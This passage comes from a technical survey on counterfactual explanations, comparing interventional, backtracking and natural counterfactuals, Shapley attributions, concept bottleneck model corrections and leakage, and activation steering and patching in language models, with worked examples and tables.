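$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.20,$$

or 40% of the difference, for a feature that the classifier ignores. With the interventional version, forcing the background to be grass leaves the animals as they were, so the expected output stays at 0.5 and grass gets a value of zero.

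Janzing and colleagues use the extreme case, in which the two features always match, so all cows are on grass and all camels are on sand. The table adds two classifiers to theirs and gives the Shapley values of shape and grass for a cow on grass.

| The classifier outputs "cow" if it detects | Conditional: shape, grass | Interventional: shape, grass |
|---|---|---|
| A cow's shape | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0 |
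| Grass | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.50 |
| Both | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The conditional values are the same for all three classifiers because the classifiers agree on every input that occurs. The interventional values differ only because they use the classifiers' outputs for camels on grass and cows on sand.

As with set B, the training labels don't determine which of these rules a network learns. Both sides are therefore right about the output for a camel on grass, which is a real property of this network but might be different in another network trained on the same photographs. A researcher can check whether it varies by training several networks from different random starts and comparing their outputs for the edited picture.

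Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor data. The interventional values were closer to each feature's known contribution. But this is weak evidence, because the contribution they used as the correct answer equals the interventional Shapley value for any linear model. Linear models also avoid the erratic extrapolation that Hooker and Mentch observed.

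### True to the model or true to the data?

The best choice may depend on the purpose, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Interventional attributions are true to the model because they give credit only to features it uses, while conditional attributions share credit among features that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data.

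In their first example, a bank's model predicts whether applicants will default on a loan, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. The researchers trained such a model on real loan data. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much more when the rankings used interventional Shapley values. This procedure suits interventional attributions because it changes each feature without altering the others, which a real applicant might not be able to do.

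Their second example is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model that tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model didn't use. A biologist using this model wants to learn about the genes, so it doesn't matter which of several equivalent ones the model uses. Changing the model can also help. When the researchers used one that spreads its weights across correlated genes, interventional attributions spread the credit too.

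Giving credit to an unused feature can sometimes be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths using four features, including age and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was not one of the four, but the conditional attributions still gave it some importance because it was correlated with them. Such attributions could also reveal that a model relies on substitutes for a protected characteristic its designers left out, though Chen and colleagues note that a simple check for correlations could find this too.

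Researchers still disagree about whether to keep an edited input inside the data distribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts the position of Janzing and colleagues with that of risk management researchers, who object that interventional methods can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the matter "a source of controversy" and calculates both versions. Conditional attributions are also harder to compute. They require an estimate of how the unknown features depend on the known ones, and errors in that estimate affect the attributions (*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, 2023).

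### Letting the causes change too

A researcher can also let a change in one feature affect others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) updates the features that the changed feature affects, and divides its total influence on the output into a direct and an indirect part. But this doesn't help when the edit darkens an old person's hair. Hair colour doesn't affect age, so the result is still an old face with dark hair.

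To avoid this combination, the edit has to change the causes of hair colour as well. The counterfactuals described so far, which follow Judea Pearl's theory, don't allow that, because they keep the original noise values and replace only the changed variable's assignment. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises the opposite approach, which keeps every assignment and changes the noise values, preferably as little as possible.

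They illustrate the difference with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. They then ask what would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot. Under Pearl's approach, the order and the signal remain, so the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner dies. Under backtracking, the first rifleman can fail to shoot only if the captain gave no signal, which requires that the court gave no order. The second rifleman therefore doesn't shoot either, and the prisoner lives.

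Backtracking may have many solutions. In another of their examples, the assignments are

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = X + Y + U_Z,$$

where the $U$s are noise. The observed values are $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$, which imply noise values of 1, 1 and −1. The table shows some answers to the question of what would have happened if $Y$ had been 3.

| Change | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
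| Replace the assignment for $Y$ (Pearl) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Change only $U_Y$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Change only $U_X$ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Change both by the same amount | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

To choose among the last three rows, the researcher needs a measure of how similar two sets of noise values are. Von Kügelgen and colleagues express this similarity as the probability of each new set given the original. If $U_X$ and $U_Y$ are equally likely to change, the last row is the most likely answer.

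Backtracking may also have no solution. If $Y$ always equals $X$, no noise values can make them different. This is an advantage for concepts linked by definition. If a model calculates total cholesterol as LDL plus HDL, backtracking can't produce a patient whose total differs from that sum.

### Natural counterfactuals

Backtracking doesn't always prevent rare combinations. In a model where hair colour depends on age and noise, changing only the noise that affects hair produces an old face with dark hair, just as Pearl's approach does. *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore explicitly requires that the new values not be too improbable, and allows only as much backtracking as is needed to meet that requirement.

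In one example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. Under Pearl's approach to the counterfactual in which Tom doesn't fall, he stands still while the bus brakes just as hard. There may be no data on anyone doing this. A more natural counterfactual is that the bus slowed down gradually, so Tom stayed on his feet.

To find such a counterfactual, let $A$ be the variable to change and $a^*$ its new value. Let $an(A)$ be the original values of $A$ and all its direct and indirect causes, and let $an(A)^*$ be their new values. The method solves

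$$\min_{an(A)^*} \lVert an(A)^* - an(A) \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A = a^* \;\text{ and }\; \epsilon < F(v_j^* \mid pa_j^*) < 1 - \epsilon \;\text{ for every } j.$$

The first expression is the total size of the changes, with each variable measured in its own standard deviations. $F(v_j^* \mid pa_j^*)$ is the probability that variable $j$ would be at or below its new value, given the new values of its direct causes. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the naturalness criterion excludes the most extreme 0.01% at each end. If changing $A$ alone satisfies the criterion, the method leaves the causes unchanged.

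Suppose again that age and hair greyness follow standard bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and that age affects greyness. Someone with an age of +2 has the expected greyness of +1.6, and a researcher changes the greyness to −2, which is very dark. The table shows what happens to age and how far the greyness is from its expected value at that age. The last column gives the change in the score of a classifier that outputs 0.1 times age, regardless of hair.

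| Counterfactual | Age | Greyness | Distance from expected greyness | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | +2.00 | −2.00 | 6.0 standard deviations | 0 |
| Natural, ε = 0.0001 | +0.29 | −2.00 | 3.7 | −0.17 |
| Backtracking, smallest squared change in noise | −0.88 | −2.00 | 2.2 | −0.29 |

Natural counterfactuals change the person's age only until the combination of age and hair color is just acceptable, so the hair is still unusually dark for that age. The third method makes the person much younger, which produces a more ordinary combination.

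### How well natural counterfactuals work

Hao and colleagues tested their method on simulated data by learning a causal model from examples and comparing its predictions with the true outcomes. Average error over the test set fell from 0.297 with Pearl's approach to 0.114 with theirs, a reduction of 61.6%. In one illustrative case, the error fell from 2.31 to 0.03, but this is weaker evidence because the published numbers for the case don't fit the paper's own equations. Those equations put the direct change only 1.2 standard deviations from the expected value, which would satisfy the naturalness criterion without any backtracking.

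That average covers only cases where the method found a natural solution, and leaving out the others alone lowers the average error. When Hao and colleagues changed a variable that had no causes, backtracking was impossible, but the average error still fell from 0.382 to 0.354.

A test on images of handwritten digits, in which thicker strokes are brighter, separates these cases. The researchers changed the brightness of about 10,000 digits and used another network to measure the thickness and brightness of the generated images. The table gives the average difference between the intended and measured values, with $\epsilon = 0.001$.

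| Cases | Number | Thickness error: direct, natural | Brightness error: direct, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct change was already natural | 5,865 | 0.159, 0.160 | 3.97, 4.01 |
| Backtracking made the change natural | 3,159 | 0.460, 0.171 | 8.95, 4.49 |
| No natural solution found | 975 | 0.450, 0.466 | 14.3, 14.1 |

The middle row is good evidence that backtracking helps the generator. One digit had a thickness of 4.7 and a brightness of 252. The direct edit lowered the brightness to 82 and should have left the thickness at 4.7, but the generated image had a measured thickness of only 2.6, so the generator had changed a cause of brightness anyway. The natural counterfactual lowered the intended thickness to 1.4, and the measured thickness was 1.8, which is much closer to the intended value.

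These results show that generators are more accurate near their training data, but not that a natural counterfactual explains a classifier better when the direct edit is already perfect. The methods also had different target images, so the one with the smaller error doesn't necessarily answer the original question better. Hao and colleagues make no such claim, and say that counterfactuals without backtracking have clear advantages for revealing causal relations when a model can infer them correctly.

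### When the original noise is uncertain

An observation doesn't always reveal the noise values behind it. If a variable is the square of its noise, an observed value of 4 is compatible with noise of either 2 or −2. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, extend backtracking to such cases using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. They choose

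$$q^* \in \arg\min_{q} W_2^2(\mu, q),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of noise values compatible with the observation. The minimum is over distributions $q$ that contain only noise values for which the unchanged assignments give the desired result. $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance by which one has to move the noise values to turn $\mu$ into $q$. Liu and colleagues prove that moving each compatible set of noise values to the nearest one that gives the desired result is optimal. In the example with the square, changing the variable from 4 to 9 moves 2 to 3 and −2 to −3. If the observation determines the noise exactly, only one point has to move, as in the last row of the table for age and hair.

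In the first version of the method, the noise variables may become dependent on one another when their values change. A second version prevents this, which can change the answer. In one example, the first version gave two equally likely outcomes, while the second gave only one.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the outcomes of Pearl's counterfactuals were possible under the original assignments. In three synthetic models, 100%, 88% and 0% of the outcomes were possible. Replacing an assignment can therefore produce outcomes that the unchanged system would never generate.

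Liu and colleagues replace the similarity measure of von Kügelgen and colleagues with a distance, but the choice of distance still affects the answer, and they describe it as a modelling choice. Their method requires the result to be possible, but not necessarily probable. It also requires knowing the causal graph, the assignments and the noise distribution. So far they have tested it only on synthetic models with at most ten variables.

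### The effect no longer belongs to one concept

Backtracking avoids an unusual input by changing other concepts, so those concepts may cause the change in a classifier's output. In the table for age and hair, the classifier doesn't use hair, yet its score falls by 0.17 or 0.29 when the hair becomes dark, entirely because the face also becomes younger. Conditional attributions have the same problem when they assign importance to a background that the classifier doesn't use.

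Set B is a more extreme case. Suppose it has no camels on grass because pasture country has only cows and desert country has only sand. Under backtracking, changing a camel's background to grass means that the photographer would have been in pasture country, so the counterfactual is a cow on grass. A classifier that responds only to shape would switch from "camel" to "cow", and a researcher who knew only that the background had changed might conclude that the classifier relied on grass.

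A researcher who uses backtracking should therefore report every concept that changed. Even then, the researcher can't tell from the result how much each one contributed. Measuring the contributions separately would require changing the concepts one at a time, which would again produce unusual inputs.

Backtracking also can't show which concept causes which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe three models of two variables that always have the same value. In one, the first variable causes the second; in another, the second causes the first; in the third, they share a common cause. All three models give the same backtracking counterfactuals.

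### Which question does each method answer?

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Change one concept alone | How does this network's output depend on the concept? |
| Train on altered inputs, then change one concept alone | On what does a network rely after learning from such inputs? |
| Average over real inputs that have the concept | What does the concept's presence predict about the network's output? |
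| Let the concept's causes change too | How would the output have differed if the concept had come to be different in the usual way? |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that backtracking suits people who want to understand or contest a decision, while interventions suit those who want to know what to do. If a bank tells an applicant to increase their income by $5,000, its prediction should include the effects of that increase, such as higher savings, but shouldn't assume a different past that would have led to a higher income.

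Suppose an old person with grey hair wants to know why a classifier labelled their photograph "retired". If they ask whether dyeing their hair would change the label, the edited picture should show their face at its current age with dark hair, even if the training data contain almost no old faces with dark hair. If they ask whether the classifier would have given the same label before their hair turned grey, the picture should show a younger face as well as dark hair.

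## What happens when a user corrects one concept in a concept bottleneck model?

Changing a concept in a photograph usually requires a generator, but a concept bottleneck model (CBM) does not need one because the concepts are part of the classifier. Its first half, the concept predictor, scores each photograph on a fixed list of concepts, such as "yellow crown". Its second half, the label predictor, chooses the label from these scores alone. A user who disagrees with a score can overwrite it and run the label predictor again.

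*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced the design and found that such corrections substantially improved accuracy. On bird photographs, however, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. The photographs come from CUB, a dataset that covers 200 bird species and labels 112 yes-or-no concepts. All photographs of a species share the same labels.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes different ways to train the label predictor. Independent training uses the true concept labels, while sequential training uses the scores from an already trained concept predictor. Joint training trains the concept predictor and label predictor together. With independent training on CUB, the label predictor receives at most 200 different combinations of concepts, out of about $5 \times 10^{33}$ possible ones.

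### Correcting one of two correlated markings

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a yellow warbler whose main colour the model gets wrong. A user sets "primary colour: yellow" to 1. The crown is now more likely to be yellow too, because yellow warblers are yellow all over, but an ordinary CBM leaves the crown's score where it was. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) states the underlying assumption as

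$$p(c_{\text{rest}} \mid x, c_{\text{corrected}}) = p(c_{\text{rest}} \mid x),$$

which means that, given the image $x$, the corrected concepts carry no information about the rest.

Suppose every bird in a training set has either both a yellow body and a yellow crown or neither. In a badly lit photograph of a warbler, the concept predictor misses both markings. Its output is wrong, but the combination occurs in training. If the user then corrects only the body colour, the label predictor receives a yellow body without a yellow crown, a combination that never occurs in training.

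The label predictor adds a weight for each marking present, subtracts 3, and converts the result into a probability of "warbler". The table shows four label predictors that agree on every bird in the collection.

| Weight of body, crown | Neither corrected | Body corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 6, 0 | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 0, 6 | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| −3, 9 | 5% | 0.2% | 95% |

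In the last row, setting a concept to its true value for the bird makes the right answer less likely. Training that penalises large weights would favour the first row, but the last row also fits the data.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call this intervention harm. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts, they define it as

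$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average error after correcting the concepts in $S$ and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is the average error without corrections. They studied models that also pass some unnamed variables to the label predictor, and found more harm when the listed concepts didn't fully determine the label. An earlier remedy trains the model to be accurate once someone has corrected every concept. This doesn't reliably prevent harm along the way, just as all four label predictors in the table are right once both markings are correct. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for any correction that increases the error, and the two remedies together made harm much rarer and smaller.

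The effect of a correction also depends on the list of concepts. In tests on synthetic pictures of robots, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that corrections usually raised accuracy but could lower it when an automated method produced the list.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry information about more than its concept, which is called leakage. For example, a model might score "yellow crown" at 0.90 for one species and 0.97 for another, although both have yellow crowns, and the label predictor could use the difference to tell them apart. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained two scores to detect the handwritten digits 4 and 5. A classifier given only these two scores could tell whether other digits were odd or even significantly better than chance.

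Leakage can hide errors in concept predictions. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2026 version), Huang, Lai and Yue masked the parts of a bird photograph relevant to several concepts. Some of those concepts' scores rose, and two of the four concept predictions shown became wrong, yet the model still classified the species correctly. This is only one photograph, but the result is what one would expect if the scores carried other information about the species.

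Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that CBMs leak because training rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. They propose adding a penalty that pulls each score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The table compares an ordinary CBM with CBMs trained with three strengths of this penalty. "Leakage" is the share of the uncertainty about some unlisted properties that the scores remove, beyond what the listed concepts reveal.

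| Model | Shapes3D: leakage, accuracy | CUB: leakage, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 18.1%, 100.0% | 3.8%, 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5%, 100.0% | 3.4%, 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2%, 32.2% | 2.8%, 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0%, 30.1% | 2.4%, 73.5% |

On Shapes3D, the label was the object's shape and the listed concepts were its colour and size, which are unrelated to shape in this dataset. A model can therefore reach 100% accuracy only if its scores leak the shape. The model with the weak penalty reached 100%, but its measured leakage was low because the measure covered only the colours of the floor and walls.

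Leakage also affected corrections. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected several concepts, the ordinary CBM's error could rise, while models with a weak or medium penalty generally improved the most. All the methods did about equally well on AwA2, a set of animal photos with little measured leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a similar penalty and reports that accuracy rose with each group of corrected concepts.

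### What value should a corrected score have?

In many CBMs, the label predictor receives logits, which are scores that can be any number. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and certainty would require an infinite logit. *Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore sets a corrected logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present, and to the 5th if it is absent. The paper calls this ad hoc, and corrections worked better in a version that used probabilities.

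Almudévar and colleagues object to the procedure itself. Let $z_j$ be the score for concept $c_j$, and let $z_{\setminus j}$ be the other scores. They write the prediction after setting the concept to $\alpha$ as

$$p(\hat y \mid c_j = \alpha, x) = \iint p(\hat y \mid z_j, z_{\setminus j})\; p(z_j \mid c_j = \alpha)\; p(z_{\setminus j} \mid x)\; dz_j\, dz_{\setminus j}.$$

The middle factor is the distribution of the score when the concept has the value $\alpha$. An ordinary CBM doesn't define this distribution, because it calculates the score from the image, not the concept. The percentile is a substitute that doesn't account for how common each score is.

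The objection is right about the model, but it overstates the problem with the data, because a researcher could collect the scores of all training images that have the concept and draw from those. If the scores leak, however, each drawn score also carries information about the image it came from, so it may not suit the image the user is correcting. With the penalty, the score depends almost entirely on the concept, and the distribution is well defined. The last factor in the formula is still a problem because it leaves the other scores unchanged.

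### Updating the other scores

Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced, learn how the scores vary together. For each image, the concept predictor outputs a mean $\mu$ for every logit and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which together define a joint bell curve. The matrix can differ between images or be the same for all of them. When a user sets the logits in $S$ to $\eta'_S$, the expected values of the others become

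$$\bar\mu_{\setminus S} = \mu_{\setminus S} + \Sigma_{\setminus S, S}\, \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\, (\eta'_S - \mu_S).$$

Suppose the logits for "yellow body" and "yellow crown" each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Raising the body's logit by 2 raises the crown's expected logit by $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. If both logits start at −1, the crown's rises to 0.6, and the probability of a yellow crown rises from about 27% to about 65%. The label predictor then mostly receives a yellow body with a yellow crown, a combination that appeared in its training data.

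Setting a corrected concept's logit to a fixed percentile can move it in the wrong direction. If the body's logit is already above the 95th percentile, confirming that the body is yellow would lower it, and the crown's logit would fall too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore only allow a shift in the direction of the correction, and they keep the shifted logit within a confidence region around the original prediction. With a 99% region, correcting a single concept shifts its logit by 2.58 standard deviations. They use the shift only to update the other concepts, because the label predictor receives the corrected concept as exactly 0 or 1.

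The update doesn't override clear evidence in the image. A male American goldfinch has a yellow body and a black cap. If the crown's logit starts at −6, the same correction raises it to −4.4, and the probability of a yellow crown is still only about 1%. In a blurred photograph, where the logit starts near −1, the update would probably make the model wrongly predict a yellow crown.

This procedure conditions on the concept and does not isolate its effect. In the third row of the table of weights, the label predictor ignores the body's colour. Even so, correcting the body raises the probability of "warbler" from about 29% to about 63%, entirely because the update makes a yellow crown more likely. That is reasonable if the user wants the best guess at the species, since the user has supplied a fact about the bird. But it would be wrong to conclude that the label predictor uses body colour. To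 find out whether it does, a researcher has to hold the crown fixed, which brings back the unfamiliar combination. (As with backtracking, the update can also run from an effect to its cause, so correcting "grey hair" to "dark hair" would lower a score for "old".)

### Adding correlations to a finished model

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the covariance matrix to an already trained CBM. They freeze the original model and train only a small module that predicts the matrix. In one version, they also correct a random 20% of the concepts during training, so that the module learns from the results.

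They tested this on CUB, always correcting the most uncertain concept first. The third column of the table shows the average accuracy as the number of corrected concepts rises from none to all.

| Model | Accuracy without corrections | Average accuracy with corrections | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 67.4% | 95.5% | 7,204 |
| Stochastic model trained from scratch | 65.5% | 96.7% | 8,134 |
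| Post-hoc module | 68.4% | 96.8% | 740 |
| Post-hoc module trained with corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 14,084 |

The post-hoc module uses the same concept and label predictors as the ordinary CBM, so the improvement comes from modelling the correlations. The 740 seconds don't include training the original CBM, so the method saves time only if a trained CBM already exists. Users can switch the module off to get the original predictions, which could matter if a regulator has approved the model.

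After the first few corrections, which are the ones a busy user is most likely to make, the post-hoc module did worse than the stochastic model trained from scratch. When Hoffmann and colleagues corrected concepts in random order, the module still beat the ordinary CBM (90.8% to 89.3%), but the version trained with corrections fell to 88.5%. They tested on only one dataset, CUB, which may suit the method especially well because every bird of a species has the same concept labels.

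*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the covariance matrix to unnamed variables that carry information missing from the list of concepts, so correcting a concept also updates these variables.

### Corrections on noisy images

A strict bottleneck is inaccurate if the listed concepts don't determine the label, so many newer models let extra information through on purpose. Concept embedding models (CEMs), for example, represent each concept with a vector calculated from the image, rather than with a single score. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues kept only 10% of the concepts in AwA2 (*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, 2025). An ordinary concept bottleneck model was then 76.3% accurate, and a CEM was 90.1% accurate.

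Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then added salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered pixels to black or white, and corrected randomly chosen concepts. In an ordinary CBM, correcting every concept gave the same accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones, because the corrected scores no longer depend on the image. A CEM stayed much less accurate on noisy images even after they corrected every concept, because its vectors still contained information from the image, which the noise had made unlike anything in training. They call this leakage poisoning.

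Their own model, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when the concept predictor is uncertain, which it tends to be on noisy images. It represents a concept that is present by

$$\mathbf{c}_i^{(+)} = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{(+)} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{(+)}(x),$$

and a concept that is absent by a similar vector. The first term is the same for all images, and $r_i^{(+)}(x)$ is the extra information from this image. $H(\hat p_i)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability that the concept is present. If this probability is 95%, the factor is 0.71 and most of the extra information gets through. At 60%, the factor is 0.03. Training also drops the extra information at random, so that the label predictor learns to work without it.

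On noisy images from the reduced version of AwA2, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate than a CEM after corrections. On clean images without corrections, it was slightly less accurate (88.7% compared with 90.1%). MixCEM doesn't always recover its full accuracy on noisy images, and a user can't correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable.

These experiments mostly concern damaged images rather than unusual combinations of concepts. One test, closer to the cows and camels, used bird photographs in which the background was correlated with the species during training but not in the test. When the list of concepts was incomplete and every concept on it was corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than a CEM variant trained to respond well to corrections.

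Extra information can also fail to help on clean but unfamiliar inputs. *Measuring What Matters* tested a CEM on robots with types of feet that were missing from training. Foot shape was not on the list of concepts. A classifier trained on the CEM's vectors for these robots identified their foot shape with 99% accuracy, while one trained on the vectors for familiar robots reached only 30% to 90%. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar robots couldn't use.

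Marconato and colleagues' GlanceNets use a VAE and reject an image if its latent values are far from those of every known class or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that a user can't correct the concepts of a rejected image. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) looks at the label predictor instead. It used datasets with a known rule for calculating the label from the concepts, and found that corrections could restore performance on noisy inputs if the label predictor had the right form of rule.

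### Removing a concept from the model

A user may also want to remove a concept for every image, for example because a model uses cats to recognise beds. In many CBMs, the label predictor is linear, which means that it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds the results. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, show how this can give an irrelevant concept a large weight. In their example, a label's logit depends only on the score $g_1$. It is zero until $g_1$ reaches 0.5 and then rises steeply. A second score, $g_2$, falls from 1 to 0 as $g_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0. Apart from some noise, the linear formula

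$$10 g_1 + 5 g_2 - 5$$

gives the right logit for every pair of scores that occurs. At $g_1 = 0.1$ and $g_2 = 0.8$, it gives 0. If a user removes $g_2$ by setting its contribution to zero, the formula gives −4. The label predictor is now calculating the logit for $g_1 = 0.1$ and $g_2 = 0$, a combination that never occurs.

Bénard and colleagues propose instead fitting an ensemble of decision trees and breaking it down into a sum of curves, usually one for each concept. The constraints of this Hoeffding decomposition give a concept a flat curve if it adds nothing to the information in the others. In the example, the curve for $g_2$ was almost flat. The proof requires the scores to have a factorised support, which entangled concepts often lack. On datasets where this condition failed, the method still selected far fewer irrelevant concepts than a linear model did.

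One test of removing concepts used MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by the objects that appear together. In one setting, most of the training images of beds also showed cats, while the test images of beds showed dogs. The researchers set the contributions of misleading concepts such as "cat" to zero without retraining the model.

| Test | Linear: before, after | Hoeffding: before, after |
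|---|---|---|
| All classes, average of six settings | 85.0%, 78.1% | 84.8%, 83.1% |
| Beds, trained with cats and tested with dogs | 78%, 0% | 87%, 82% |

The linear model no longer recognised any beds. The difference between the methods was largest in the two settings with beds. In one of the four settings with tables, removal lowered accuracy by about 6 points for both methods.

Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model relied entirely on the misleading concept, but their result doesn't prove this. Removing a large positive contribution lowers the score for "bed" relative to the other labels, even if other concepts still count in its favour. Removing concepts also unbalanced the Hoeffding model in their test on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Without the background concepts, the model's accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 58% to 98%,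 but its accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 89% to 36%, and its overall accuracy fell from 70.4% to 61.4%. Retraining the model on the remaining concepts raised overall accuracy to 72.7%, so those concepts contained enough information to classify the birds at least as well as before.

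## Does editing a concept inside a language model cause the same problem?

Instead of changing one concept in a text, a researcher can edit a language model's activations. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input, so an edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer. During training, those later layers received only activations that the model computed from unedited text. An edited activation may be one that no text would produce, in which case the later layers' response is as hard to interpret as a classifier's response to a camel on grass.

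### Three ways to edit an activation

Steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

For example, to make replies more formal, a researcher can average the model's activations over formal texts, subtract the average over informal ones, and use the difference as $v$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

Patching copies part of an activation from one input (the source) into the activation for another (the target). The part may be a few coordinates or, after a rotation, a few combinations of coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains this rotation so that copying the chosen part changes the output as if one variable in a simple description of the task had changed.

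The third method uses a sparse autoencoder. Like a VAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its internal variables, called features, number in the thousands, and only a few are active for any one activation. Each feature has a direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's value. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a first name. A researcher can change a feature's value to move the activation along that feature's direction.

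Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested an example of each method on language models. They compared the edited activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. They then subtracted a baseline, the distance between two sets of natural activations. For all three methods, the edited activations diverged from the natural ones by more than this baseline.

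The researchers tested the sparse autoencoder by encoding and decoding the activations without changing any feature. The divergence therefore came from imperfect reconstruction, as it can when a VAE encodes and decodes a photograph.

### Exchanging coordinates

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the natural ones fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ from the origin, so it lies outside the disc. If the natural activations are spread evenly over the disc, copying the first coordinate of one random activation into another gives a point outside the disc about one time in ten.

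Grant and colleagues prove which sets avoid this. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of natural activations and $I_i$ the set of values that coordinate $i$ takes in it. Every exchange of coordinates stays inside $\mathcal{M}$ if and only if

$$\mathcal{M} = I_1 \times I_2 \times \cdots \times I_d.$$

If $\mathcal{M}$ has this form, an exchange can only produce another of its combinations. Conversely, suppose every exchange stays inside $\mathcal{M}$, and let $(t_1, \dots, t_d)$ be any combination of values that occur separately. We can start with a natural activation whose first coordinate is $t_1$, copy in $t_2$ from a natural activation that has that value, and continue through $t_d$. Each step is an exchange, so the final combination is also natural.

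This condition is factorised support, applied to activations. If $\mathcal{M}$ is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes, so even a tilted box does not meet the condition.

DAS rotates the axes before it exchanges coordinates, and a suitable rotation could align them with the sides of a tilted box. But DAS chooses the rotation that best controls the output, so the natural activations may not fill a box along those axes. The theorem also covers only whether an activation can occur, so an exchange can still produce a combination that is possible but extremely rare, as with height and foot length.

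### A flipped decision through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how a steering vector can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. The network takes an activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ and computes three units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

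The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The steering vector is the average for A minus the average for B, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it should turn B into A.

| Activation | Values | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
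| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the two A activations | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

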